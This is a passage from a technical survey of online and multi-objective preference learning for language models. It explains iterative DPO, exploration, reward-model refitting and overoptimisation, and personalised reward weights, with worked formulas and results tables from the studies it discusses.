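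Even when the weights are known, the policy may not follow them. Gupta and colleagues asked three policies for help using a fake identity to get a job at a bank, with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. The policy trained by reinforcement learning gave instructions for inventing a CV, the Rewards-in-Context policy gave similar instructions with a warning, and the MO-ODPO policy advised against the plan and listed its risks. The researchers count MO-ODPO's answer as a success because it was both helpful and harmless, yet it gave the user less of the requested help than the other two did. They acknowledge that weights in a prompt can guide a policy's answers but cannot guarantee them.

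## Preference learning in rounds

MO-ODPO has "online" in its name because the current policy writes the responses it learns from at every step. The reward models that label those responses never change, though, and some researchers would not call that online. The word can mean any of three things:

- The responses come from the current policy instead of an old dataset.
- New preference labels arrive during training.
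- The developer refits the reward model to the new labels.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines online RLHF by the collection of new labels, while *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as updating the reward model and the policy together. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls a method offline unless it collects new human labels during training. By this definition, PPO with a fixed reward model is offline, although it samples from the current policy at every step. *RLHF Workflow*, which several of the same researchers published in 2024 as a recipe for online RLHF, is also offline by this definition because a fixed reward model supplies all its labels.

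The table below sorts the main methods in this section. Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed online AI feedback, in which a language model compares the current policy's responses during training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) refitted the reward model in each of four rounds. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy continually as labels arrived.

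| Method | Responses from the current policy? | New labels during training? | Refits the reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no | no | no |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | yes | no, only scores | no |
| Online AI feedback | yes | yes, from a language model | has no separate one |
| MO-ODPO and RLHF Workflow | yes | yes, from fixed reward models | no |
| Xiong and colleagues' algorithm | yes | yes, from people (simulated in tests) | yes |
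| Wolf and colleagues' rounds | yes | yes, from simulated people | yes |
| Asghari and colleagues' algorithm | yes | yes | yes, continually |
| Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta | yes | yes, from people | yes |

DPO complicates the last column because a policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward, which each new round refits. In RLHF Workflow, however, the labels come from a fixed reward model, so refitting only makes the implicit reward a better copy of that model.

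### Why fixed comparisons stop being enough

Suppose a starting model answers a prompt with A 50% of the time, B 49.9% of the time and C 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 1.0, 0.5 and 0. A thousand pairs of responses from this model contain C about twice, so the reward model has almost no evidence about C. Say it scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 1.5.

With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/0.1}$. C's probability rises from 0.1% to about 23%, even though C is the worst answer. The error did no harm while the policy rarely wrote C, and accuracy on held-out comparisons from the starting model would not have revealed it.

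Xiong and colleagues give a formula for the loss. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one, $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ the policies that are optimal for each, and $J$ the average true reward minus the KL penalty. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi).$$

The term $\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]$ measures how far the reward model underrates what the best policy would write, and is practically zero here. The term $\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]$ measures how far the reward model overrates what the trained policy writes, which is $0.23\times1.5\approx0.34$. The KL term subtracts 0.03, so the trained policy is about 0.32 worse than the best one. Overrating is the harder problem in general, because training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

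A developer who can't collect more labels can be pessimistic and subtract an estimate of uncertainty from each reward, as Xiong and colleagues do, so that the result is unlikely to exceed the true value. Taking the lowest score from several reward models, as Coste and colleagues did, is a rough version of this. Subtracting 1.0 from C's score cuts C's probability to about 0.001%. But the developer would make the same deduction if C were an excellent answer that the starting model rarely gave, and training would never reveal the mistake.

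About 40% of pairs sampled from the trained policy contain C, and people who compare it with A choose A 73% of the time. A few dozen of these new labels are enough to show that 1.5 was far too high. The labels must come from a more accurate source than the old reward model, which would score C higher every time.

### A main policy and an exploring policy

Xiong and colleagues' algorithm uses two policies, so that one can do its best while the other gathers information. Each round has four steps:

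1. The program fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to all the comparisons so far.
2. It computes the main policy, which is optimal for that reward with the usual KL penalty. The penalty always measures distance from the original starting model.
3. It chooses an exploring policy whose responses differ from the main policy's in ways that past comparisons say little about.
4. Each policy answers a batch of prompts, people compare the two answers to each prompt, and the results join the dataset.

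Step 3 needs a measure of uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues have one for the case where the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi$ turns a prompt and response into $d$ known features, and $\theta$ holds the $d$ unknown weights. A comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' features, $z=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$. The matrix

$$\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{past comparisons}} z\,z^\top$$

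records which differences people have already judged, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The uncertainty of a new comparison is

$$\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}.$$

For example, suppose the two features are detail and humour. If people have judged 99 pairs that differed by 1 only in detail, then with $\lambda=1$ the matrix has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Another pair that differs by 1 only in detail has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/100}=0.1$. A pair that differs by 1 only in humour has an uncertainty of 1, so the exploring policy should be either more or less humorous than the main policy. Three comparisons of such pairs would halve that uncertainty.

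This number deserves the name "uncertainty" because of an inequality. If two candidate weight vectors $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ give nearly the same reward differences on all past comparisons, they can disagree about a new one only to the extent that

$$\big|(\theta_1-\theta_2)^\top z\big|\le\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|_{\Sigma}.$$

The last factor measures how much they disagree on the old data. The uncertainty can also be large only a limited number of times. With ten features, $\lambda=1$ and differences of length at most 1, it can exceed 0.5 at most 228 times, however long the process continues.

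An exploring policy that maximised uncertainty alone might write gibberish, which nobody has compared either. Xiong and colleagues therefore allow only policies $\pi'$ whose distance from the main policy costs no more than the information they bring:

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{main}}\big)\le\Gamma(\pi'),$$

where $\Gamma$ is a multiple of the total uncertainty of the difference between the two policies' average features. With high probability, the best policy $\pi^*$ is always inside this set. As the uncertainty shrinks, so does the set, and the exploring policy is forced towards the best policy too.

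The theorem concerns how many labels the algorithm needs. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, it needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $d$ and a total number of comparisons of about

$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. $B$ is a limit on the size of the weights. Halving the permitted shortfall takes four times as many labels. A larger $B$ is far more expensive, since going from $B=1$ to $B=5$ multiplies the bound by almost 900. When rewards can differ that much, people may choose the same response nearly every time, and such choices reveal little about the size of the difference. The theorem promises only that at least one round produces a good main policy, so the algorithm picks the winner with a validation set.

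The main advantage of the guarantee is that it does not require the initial dataset to cover good responses. It assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is linear in features known beforehand, and that the program can compute the optimal policy exactly. None of these assumptions holds for a language model. The features change as the network trains. The bound would also require thousands of rounds for a network with thousands of features, while the experiments below use three. The theorem motivates the algorithm's design but does not predict how a real run will go.

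Xiong and colleagues show that the starting model can replace the exploring policy if the initial dataset is already diverse. The comparisons then need to cover only the difference between the best policy and the starting model, and each round's main policy supplies better examples of the best policy's responses.

Other researchers build exploration into the loss. Dong and colleagues describe three methods from 2024, including Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), that add a term to the DPO loss favouring the more optimistic of the rewards that fit the data. Pessimism suits fixed data, but here the policy can try responses that might be good, because new labels correct it if they are not. Another of the three, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), needs no separate exploring policy. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), VPO draws both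 answers from the current policy and adds a regularising term to the reward model's loss. Its total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ under mild assumptions, so the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth with a hundred times as many rounds.

### Three rounds with a reward model in place of people

Nobody has a formula for the uncertainty of a large neural network, and few open-source developers can pay for human labels. RLHF Workflow replaces both. Dong and colleagues started from Llama-3 8B, which they fine-tuned on public instruction data. They labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry reward model that later became ArmoRM's backbone. They divided 60,000 prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and each round went as follows:

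1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7 (a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random).
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The program pairs the best response with the worst and drops the pair if the two are identical.
4. DPO trains the policy on the pairs from all rounds so far, with the original fine-tuned model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

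Dong and colleagues give the number of responses per prompt as 8 where they explain the method and 16 where they describe the data. Picking the best of $n$ responses moves the distribution only a short way. Give each response the rank $u$, the share of the policy's responses that score lower. For a single random response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the KL divergence from the policy is

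$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is about 1.2 for $n=8$ and 1.8 for $n=16$. Ties between scores make the true divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. The bound grows slowly with $n$. Gao and colleagues went up to $n=60{,}000$ and reached only 10, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning run passed 25.

Best-of-$n$ sampling therefore keeps the exploring policy close to the main one, as the theory requires, but it is less clear that this method finds uncertain comparisons. Dong and colleagues reason that the best and worst responses differ the most, so comparing them provides a lot of information. But a large gap between scores may just as well mean that the better response is obvious. In the earlier example, the most informative comparisons involve humour, and the program would pick them only if the reward model happened to score humour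 very high or very low.

The main results come from three chatbot benchmarks that use language models as judges. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with answers from a version of GPT-4. Its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from a public chatbot site and does not correct for length. In MT-Bench, the judge rates two-turn conversations out of 10.

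| Llama-3 8B, trained with | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |
| Meta's own method | 22.9 | 8.16 | 20.6 |

Part of the 8.8-point gain from offline DPO to three rounds could come from differences in the data or the number of training passes, rather than from working in rounds. The offline policy trained for one pass on Nectar, a public preference dataset. The three-round policy trained for two passes on pairs with different prompts, different responses and a different source of labels. On tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the two policies scored within about 1.5 points of each other, so the rounds mostly changed how the policy converses. In the examples that Dong and colleagues print, its answers became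 more detailed and used more lists and bold text.

They also repeated the three rounds with a length penalty and with another reward model. The penalty deducts 0.001 points for each character. The other reward model is UltraRM-13B, which Cui and colleagues released with UltraFeedback.

| Labels from | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average length | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
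| Dong and colleagues' reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 | 80.7 |
| The same, with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 | 78.8 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 | 78.9 |

With UltraRM as the reward model, three rounds of training scored worse on AlpacaEval 2 than offline DPO. Switching reward models changed the score by 10.6 points, more than the apparent gain from training in rounds. UltraRM's scores correlated more strongly with response length, averaging 0.19 compared with 0.06 for Dong and colleagues' model, and the policy trained with it wrote the longest answers.

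The length penalty shortened answers by 42% and raised the length-controlled score by 6.8 points, but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7.0. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewards long answers, which would also explain why UltraRM's policy beat the concise one there. They could have raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.8, but results on academic tests then dropped significantly. They chose which policy to release by having people look at its answers to random prompts.

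The same reward model replaced human judges in every round. Each additional round can push the policy further toward that model's preferences, including its mistakes, and Dong and colleagues observe that the rounds amplify length bias.

### Rounds with equal numbers of labels

Xiong and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on a smaller scale. UltraRM, rather than people, labelled the pairs and measured the final quality, so its score was the true reward by definition. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA model, and every method used at most 77,000 labels. Offline DPO used 77,000 pairs from the starting model. The iterative version began with 25,000 of these and used the remaining 52,000 labels on new responses over three rounds.

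They included two methods that sample new responses but get no new labels. Rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) fits a reward model to the 77,000 pairs and uses it to filter the starting model's responses until they resemble what the optimal policy would write. It then runs DPO on the filtered responses. RSO rejects nearly all the responses it samples. If the best response scores 1 point above a typical one and $\beta=0.1$, it accepts about $e^{-10}$ of them, or one in 22,000. Xiong and colleagues' multi-step version goes through 11 policies with gradually weaker KL penalties, and each step accepts about 40% of the responses from the previous step.

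| Method | New labels | True reward, similar prompts | True reward, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | 0 | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | 0 | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | 0 | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 |

In this setting, training in rounds beat offline DPO with the same number of labels. But multi-step RSO achieved 85% of the gain on similar prompts without any new labels. Most of the benefit came from training the policy on better responses, and the rest came from having the judge label them. Multi-step RSO's answers were as long as offline DPO's, so length doesn't explain its result. The three-round policy's answers were 9% longer, which may account for some of its small lead over multi-step RSO. GPT-4, used as a separate judge on 100 prompts, preferred the three-round policy 42 times and offline DPO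 13 times. When it compared multi-step RSO with offline DPO, it preferred multi-step RSO 37 times and offline DPO 24 times.

The experiment also did not test exploring policies, because Xiong and colleagues took the second answer in each pair from the starting model. Their theory permits this when the initial data are diverse.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for three rounds with best-of-8 sampling. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose each round, reaching 24.2%, but its win rate without the length correction was 30.5%. The difference suggests that the policy had also learned UltraRM's bias toward long answers.

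### Refitting the reward model

To test whether refitting prevents overoptimisation, researchers use Gao and colleagues' simulation, in which a large reward model, instead of people, labels pairs of responses to train smaller ones. In that study, the large model always labelled the response it scored higher as the better one, so its labels lacked the inconsistency of human labels. The small models needed about 2,000 comparisons before they did much better than chance.

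Under reinforcement learning, the true reward followed a different curve from the one for best-of-$n$ sampling:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. It peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. A policy trained by reinforcement learning travels much further from its starting point before it reaches the peak, so a KL divergence that is dangerous for one method can be harmless for the other. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

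*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) runs a larger version of this simulation, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and training models with up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, fits the results well. Because $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% over that range, collecting more comparisons of the same kind adds little.

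Wolf and colleagues extended the test to several rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the judge had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the judge labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels and used it to train the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds and measured the true reward on 2,000 other instructions.

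After one round, the policy overoptimised so badly that the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. After four rounds with refitting, the true reward stayed positive even at those divergences, provided that each round restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model. The gap between learned and true reward narrowed with every round, but only slightly after about the third, and some overoptimisation remained in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and true rewards, because averages can hide errors among the highest scores. At high KL divergences, the distributions moved apart again in every round.

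Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, particularly at KL divergences from 50 to 200. Pooling gives the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, so part of its advantage may come from quantity alone. Another configuration discards the old labels and trains each reward model only on the newest 1,000 instructions. The fourth reward model then has no more data than the first, but its data come from a later policy. This also improved greatly on the first round, though less than pooling did, so which policy the comparisons come from matters as well as how many there are. Wolf and colleagues had only four seeds for this configuration.

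Combining old reward models helped less than combining old labels. When the models had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their parameters did no better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to combining the labels by the fourth round.

### Restarting or continuing

Restarting from the original model each round discards the policy's progress, but it was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Refitting the reward model did not fix this. Long training had made the policy's outputs less varied, which leaves PPO with few alternatives to reinforce. They also tried starting each round with parameters partway between those the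 previous round started and ended with. Results improved steadily, and more so with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

Dong and colleagues continued from the previous policy and saw no loss compared with restarting, while halving the training time. One difference is the KL penalty. They always measured distance from the original model, with $\beta=0.1$. Wolf and colleagues used $\beta=0.0001$ and, for the mixed starting points, measured distance from the new start. A moving reference weakens the penalty in a way that is easy to miss. If the reward stays the same and each round uses the last policy as its reference, the exponential factors multiply:

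$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{T-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\cdots\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Four rounds then have the same optimum as one round with a quarter of the penalty. Xiong and colleagues keep the original model as the reference for this reason. No experiment here isolates the effect of the reference model from the other differences, which include DPO versus PPO and a policy twenty times larger, so the choice of reference is only a likely explanation.

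### Why responses from the current policy help

Researchers disagree about what produces the gains. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* attributes them to coverage. Fixed comparisons provide too little information about the responses a better policy would write, and sampling from the current policy provides more. Wolf and colleagues' results support this explanation, because their reward model improved when they used only the newest labels, without enlarging its dataset.

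Coverage of the reward model's data cannot explain the results of multi-step RSO, because its reward model was trained on no new labels. Xiong and colleagues suspect that judging is easier to learn than writing. For example, a reward model only needs to recognise politeness, while a policy has to produce it in every sentence. The same 77,000 comparisons may therefore teach a reward model more than they teach a policy directly, and the policy could then learn the rest from the reward model's labels on new responses. Dong and colleagues make the same conjecture to justify using a reward model in place of people. If the conjecture is right, offline DPO fails to use some of the information in its labels.

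Others stress exploration, the deliberate search for uncertain comparisons. The theorems support it, but they compare it with worst cases in which ordinary sampling might never produce the informative response. A language model already samples randomly, so the current policy may produce enough variety without deliberate exploration. Neither RLHF Workflow's main result nor the test with equal labels compares exploration with drawing two ordinary samples from the current policy.

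The explanations can all be true at different stages. Early on, the policy is close to the data and a fixed reward model scores its responses mostly correctly, so relabelling provides most of the benefit. Once the policy has moved far from the starting model, the fixed reward model makes errors that more relabelling makes worse and only new judgements can correct. Xiong and colleagues rank relabelling second, behind new human feedback.

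### Rounds in large training runs

Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023, for Llama 2, ran the complete cycle with human raters. About once a week, they had crowdworkers compare answers from new policies, then retrained. To get pairs of answers that differed enough to be worth comparing, Anthropic used policies saved at different points in training, and Meta varied the sampling temperature. Meta began with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training data while it collected 1.4 million of its own. Anthropic restarted the policy from its fine-tuned model in every round, which was the safest choice in Wolf and colleagues' later simulation. Wolf and colleagues call such rounds widespread in industry, but the examples they cite date from 2022 or earlier.

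Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, nearly eliminate separate rounds by updating the reward model as choices come in. Their algorithm uses the reward model to train a Gemma policy with reinforcement learning. The reward model also estimates its own uncertainty, which the algorithm uses to explore, and the algorithm adds a small positive nudge to every reinforcement signal. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained offline on 200,000. They attribute this tenfold reduction to the nudge, the uncertainty estimates and the exploration together, so it doesn't measure the effect of refitting alone. Extrapolating from their results, they expect a million labels to match a billion offline ones. Much of the reduction in labels depends on which comparisons the algorithm requests, and choosing informative ones matters even more when the labels have to come from one particular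 person.

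## Learning whose priorities to use from new feedback

Refitting a whole reward model takes thousands of comparisons, far more than one person will supply. If the model already scores named objectives, a developer can keep the scores fixed and learn only the weight a particular person gives each objective. With five objectives and weights that sum to one, the developer has to estimate only four numbers.

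### What a few choices reveal

Suppose each response has a score for helpfulness and a score for safety, and a person gives helpfulness the weight $w$ and safety the weight $1-w$. She chooses a response with scores (0.9, 0.3) over one with scores (0.5, 0.9). If her choices follow the weighted sum, then

$$0.9w+0.3(1-w)>0.5w+0.9(1-w)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w>0.6.$$

She then chooses (0.7, 0.6) over (0.8, 0.2), which gives

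$$0.7w+0.6(1-w)>0.8w+0.2(1-w)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w<0.8.$$

Two choices have ruled out four fifths of the possible weights. A pair's tipping point is the weight at which both responses have the same total, and the person's choice shows which side of it their weight is on. A good next question is (0.8, 0.2) against (0.5, 0.9), because its tipping point is 0.7 and either answer halves the remaining range. Starting from the full range, seven questions chosen this way would locate the weight to within 0.01. A pair in which one response is better on both objectives provides no information about the weight, because the person would choose that response at any weight.

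These limits assume that people never slip. One careless answer could exclude the true weight for good, and two contradictory answers would leave no weight at all. The Bradley-Terry model turns each limit into a slope instead. In the example, the preferred response leads by $w-0.6$ in the first pair and by $0.4-0.5w$ in the second. If we multiply these leads by 10, much as ArmoRM scales its totals, the probability of seeing both choices is

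$$\sigma\big(10(w-0.6)\big)\;\sigma\big(10(0.4-0.5w)\big).$$

If all weights were equally probable before she answered, each weight's probability afterwards is proportional to this product. The probability that the weight lies between 0.6 and 0.8 has risen from 20% to about 41%. It would be 100% if she never made mistakes. The most probable weight is about 0.73. If she sees the first pair again and picks the other response, no weight satisfies all three hard limits, but the peak of the distribution only shifts to about 0.58.

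### MORAL

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) keeps a distribution of this kind and updates it while a policy trains. The method, Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, is for agents that act in simulated worlds, and its reward vector has one entry per expert instead of one per quality. Each expert demonstrates how to behave, and the method learns a reward function from the demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In this technique, a policy learns to imitate the demonstrations while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the imitation from the original. The expert's reward function is extracted from the discriminator. The developer can also add a hand-written reward for the agent's main task to the vector.

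The program then repeats three steps:

1. PPO trains the policy on a weighted sum of the rewards, using the average weights under the current distribution.
2. The program samples pairs of the policy's recent runs and keeps the pair that scores highest on a query rule.
3. A person picks the better run, and the program updates the distribution with the Bradley-Terry formula.

For two runs $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the query rule maximises

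$$\min\Big(\mathbb E_w\big[P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\mid w)\big],\;\mathbb E_w\big[P(\tau_2\succ\tau_1\mid w)\big]\Big).$$

The two averages sum to one, so the best possible score is 0.5, and the program selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict. This works well when different weights lead to different predictions. But two runs with identical rewards also score 0.5, because both answers are equally likely under every weight, so the answer gives no information about the weights.

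Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in grid worlds, with a program answering the comparison questions. In one, an agent has 75 steps in which to escort six lost people and operate a fire extinguisher. The hand-written reward counts only time at the extinguisher, and the reward for helping people is learned from 50 demonstrations. After 25 questions, the policy saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. A policy trained with an ordinary reward model, which learned from 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps there. The difference in comparisons overstates the benefit of learning weights alone, because MORAL also used the demonstrations and the hand-written reward.

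A larger world had three goals: delivering packages, helping people and cleaning tiles. With 25 questions, most policies came close to the requested ratio between the goals. When the query rule picked the questions, asking more of them steadily improved the match, but 50 randomly chosen questions gave a worse match than 25. Making 10% of the answers random sharply worsened the match, but even with 30% random answers, the query rule did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

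### Rewards that people can read as a tree

People can't tell from a weight on "expert 2" what expert 2 rewards. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) also learns the parts of the reward from comparisons, but restricts them to a form people can read. The reward is a binary tree in which each branching point tests one measurement, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 5.84. Each leaf gives a fixed reward for every time step whose test results lead to it.

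The program first estimates how good each run was from people's comparisons and spreads that value evenly over the run's time steps. It then splits the tree's leaves where doing so explains the estimates better, and removes splits that improve its predictions too little to justify a larger tree. When choosing which runs to ask about, it adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each run's estimated value. This favours runs that might be very good and helps to find those whose predicted reward is too high. Each experiment used 600 to 620 comparisons, or about an hour of a person's time.

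By reading the tree, Bewley and Lecue could explain why their policy sometimes ignored the goal in RoboCar, a task in which a car must drive to a goal. They had trained the reward on people's comparisons of old recorded runs. The top of the tree sensibly gave the highest reward for being close to the goal, but further down, the tree penalised leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and most successful recorded runs had driven straight ahead, so the learned reward treated driving straight as part of the task. Bewley and Lecue also compared two late episodes by counting the time spent in each leaf. Both episodes ranked in the top 10% by learned reward, but the car reached the goal in one and drove straight ahead with the goal behind it in the other.

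They then let a person compare the policy's own runs as it trained. When they stopped collecting comparisons after 100 episodes, a simulated moon lander kept scoring higher on the learned reward while its true performance fell. The tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, so the lander crashed. When they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the tree rewarded slow descents and penalised fast ones, and the landings became softer.

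The tree is readable because its tests use a few physical measurements. Written answers don't come with such measurements. A developer could build a tree on ArmoRM's scores, but if the "helpfulness" score partly measured length, every test on helpfulness would also partly be a test of length.

### Choosing which qualities to ask about

Choosing questions well can also improve the objective scores themselves. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten objectives, called concepts, including correctness, safety and readability. Labelling all ten for every pair of responses is expensive, so the program chooses which pairs to ask about and which concept to ask about for each.

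Like ArmoRM, their reward model combines its concept scores using weights that depend on the prompt. It takes its features from Llama-2 7B and predicts a mean and a variance for each score instead of a single value. It trains jointly on labels for which response is better overall and labels for which is better on a given concept. It also avoids some faults they see in ArmoRM, such as duplicate objectives and ratings that cover only some of the data.

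Their best rule for choosing questions is expected information gain. It depends on entropy $H$, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. If $p(s\mid\theta)$ is the probability of label $s$ according to a model with parameters $\theta$, the gain is

$$H\big[\mathbb E_\theta\,p(s\mid\theta)\big]-\mathbb E_\theta\Big[H\big[p(s\mid\theta)\big]\Big].$$

(Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that would make every gain zero or negative.) Suppose the plausible models' average prediction is 50% for each of two questions. For the first, every model predicts 50%, so the gain is $1-1=0$. For the second, half of the models predict 90% and half predict 10%. Each of these predictions has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is $1-0.47=0.53$ bits. MORAL's rule gives both questions the same score, while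 this rule picks the second, where the models' predictions differ.

They compared information gain with three other rules: choosing a concept at random, choosing the one with the highest predicted variance, and using an "influence" score that combines this variance with how much the reward would change if the concept took a fixed value. In five runs on UltraFeedback's responses, information gain improved concept accuracy fastest and the influence score came second, while choosing by variance made little difference. The paper plots these accuracies without stating values. Accuracy on overall preferences was similar under every rule.

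We can learn little from that last result about whether the ten concepts capture what people want. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers computed the overall preferences as a weighted sum of them, so nothing outside the ten concepts could have affected a preference. Choosing the questions also stopped helping when the researchers used features from Llama-3 8B, which already correlated strongly with the concepts. They suspect that Llama-3 8B had seen UltraFeedback during its original training.

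### Learning weights from demonstrations

People can also show what they want by giving example answers instead of comparing answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) infers a reward from such examples with a method called PARED. It describes each answer by eight features: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a language model, the length, and the proportions of several topics. A logistic regression $D$ learns to distinguish the examples from the policy's own answers, and the reward is $\log D$, which is high for answers that resemble the examples. PARED refits $D$ as the policy changes, so it stops rewarding features that no longer separate the policy's answers from the examples.

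To adapt answers to an audience, the researchers collected 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and fitted a separate reward for each group. One policy was trained on both rewards, with the audience stated in its input. The table gives each policy's win rate against the original 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, as judged by another language model and excluding ties.

| Training after fine-tuning on the demonstrations | Adult | Child |
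|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on the average of helpfulness and harmlessness | 68.6% | 79.0% |
| DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% |
| PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% |

Maximising helpfulness and harmlessness with equal weights made the fine-tuned policy worse, while PARED improved it for both audiences. PARED also used length and topics, so its learned weights may not explain the whole difference. When the policy wasn't fine-tuned first, both rewards reached about 72% for the two audiences together, compared with 79% for fine-tuning alone.

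PARED's reward is easier to inspect than a neural network because its features have names, but the regression also uses their squares and products, for a total of 44 coefficients, so the effect of length depends on the other seven features. A demonstration also doesn't show which of its features the writer cared about. If the writers' answers are longer than the policy's, length helps to identify them and therefore earns reward. Wiliński and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind through length. GPT-5.1 wrote all the demonstrations, so the "child" reward reflects how a language model writes for children.

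### Personal reward models

Most personal reward models of 2025 and 2026 have no named objectives. They learn a few shared reward components from many people's comparisons and then fit each person's weights on them. In Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, the reward for person $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,R_k(x,y),\qquad w_{u,k}\ge0,\quad \sum_k w_{u,k}=1.$$

Training fits the components $R_k$ together with the weights of everyone in the dataset. When a new person arrives, the components stay fixed and only that person's weights need fitting.

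Other designs differ in which part of the reward model they personalize. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a method that, like MORAL, infers a distribution over a new person's weights, using a small set of choices. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025), each person has a small matrix that is combined with a shared matrix to modify the reward network itself.

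Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, at Google DeepMind, analyse how to collect the data for the shared components. With $m$ raters and $n$ comparisons from each, their bound on the gap between training error and true error shrinks roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac1m\Big(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\Big)},$$

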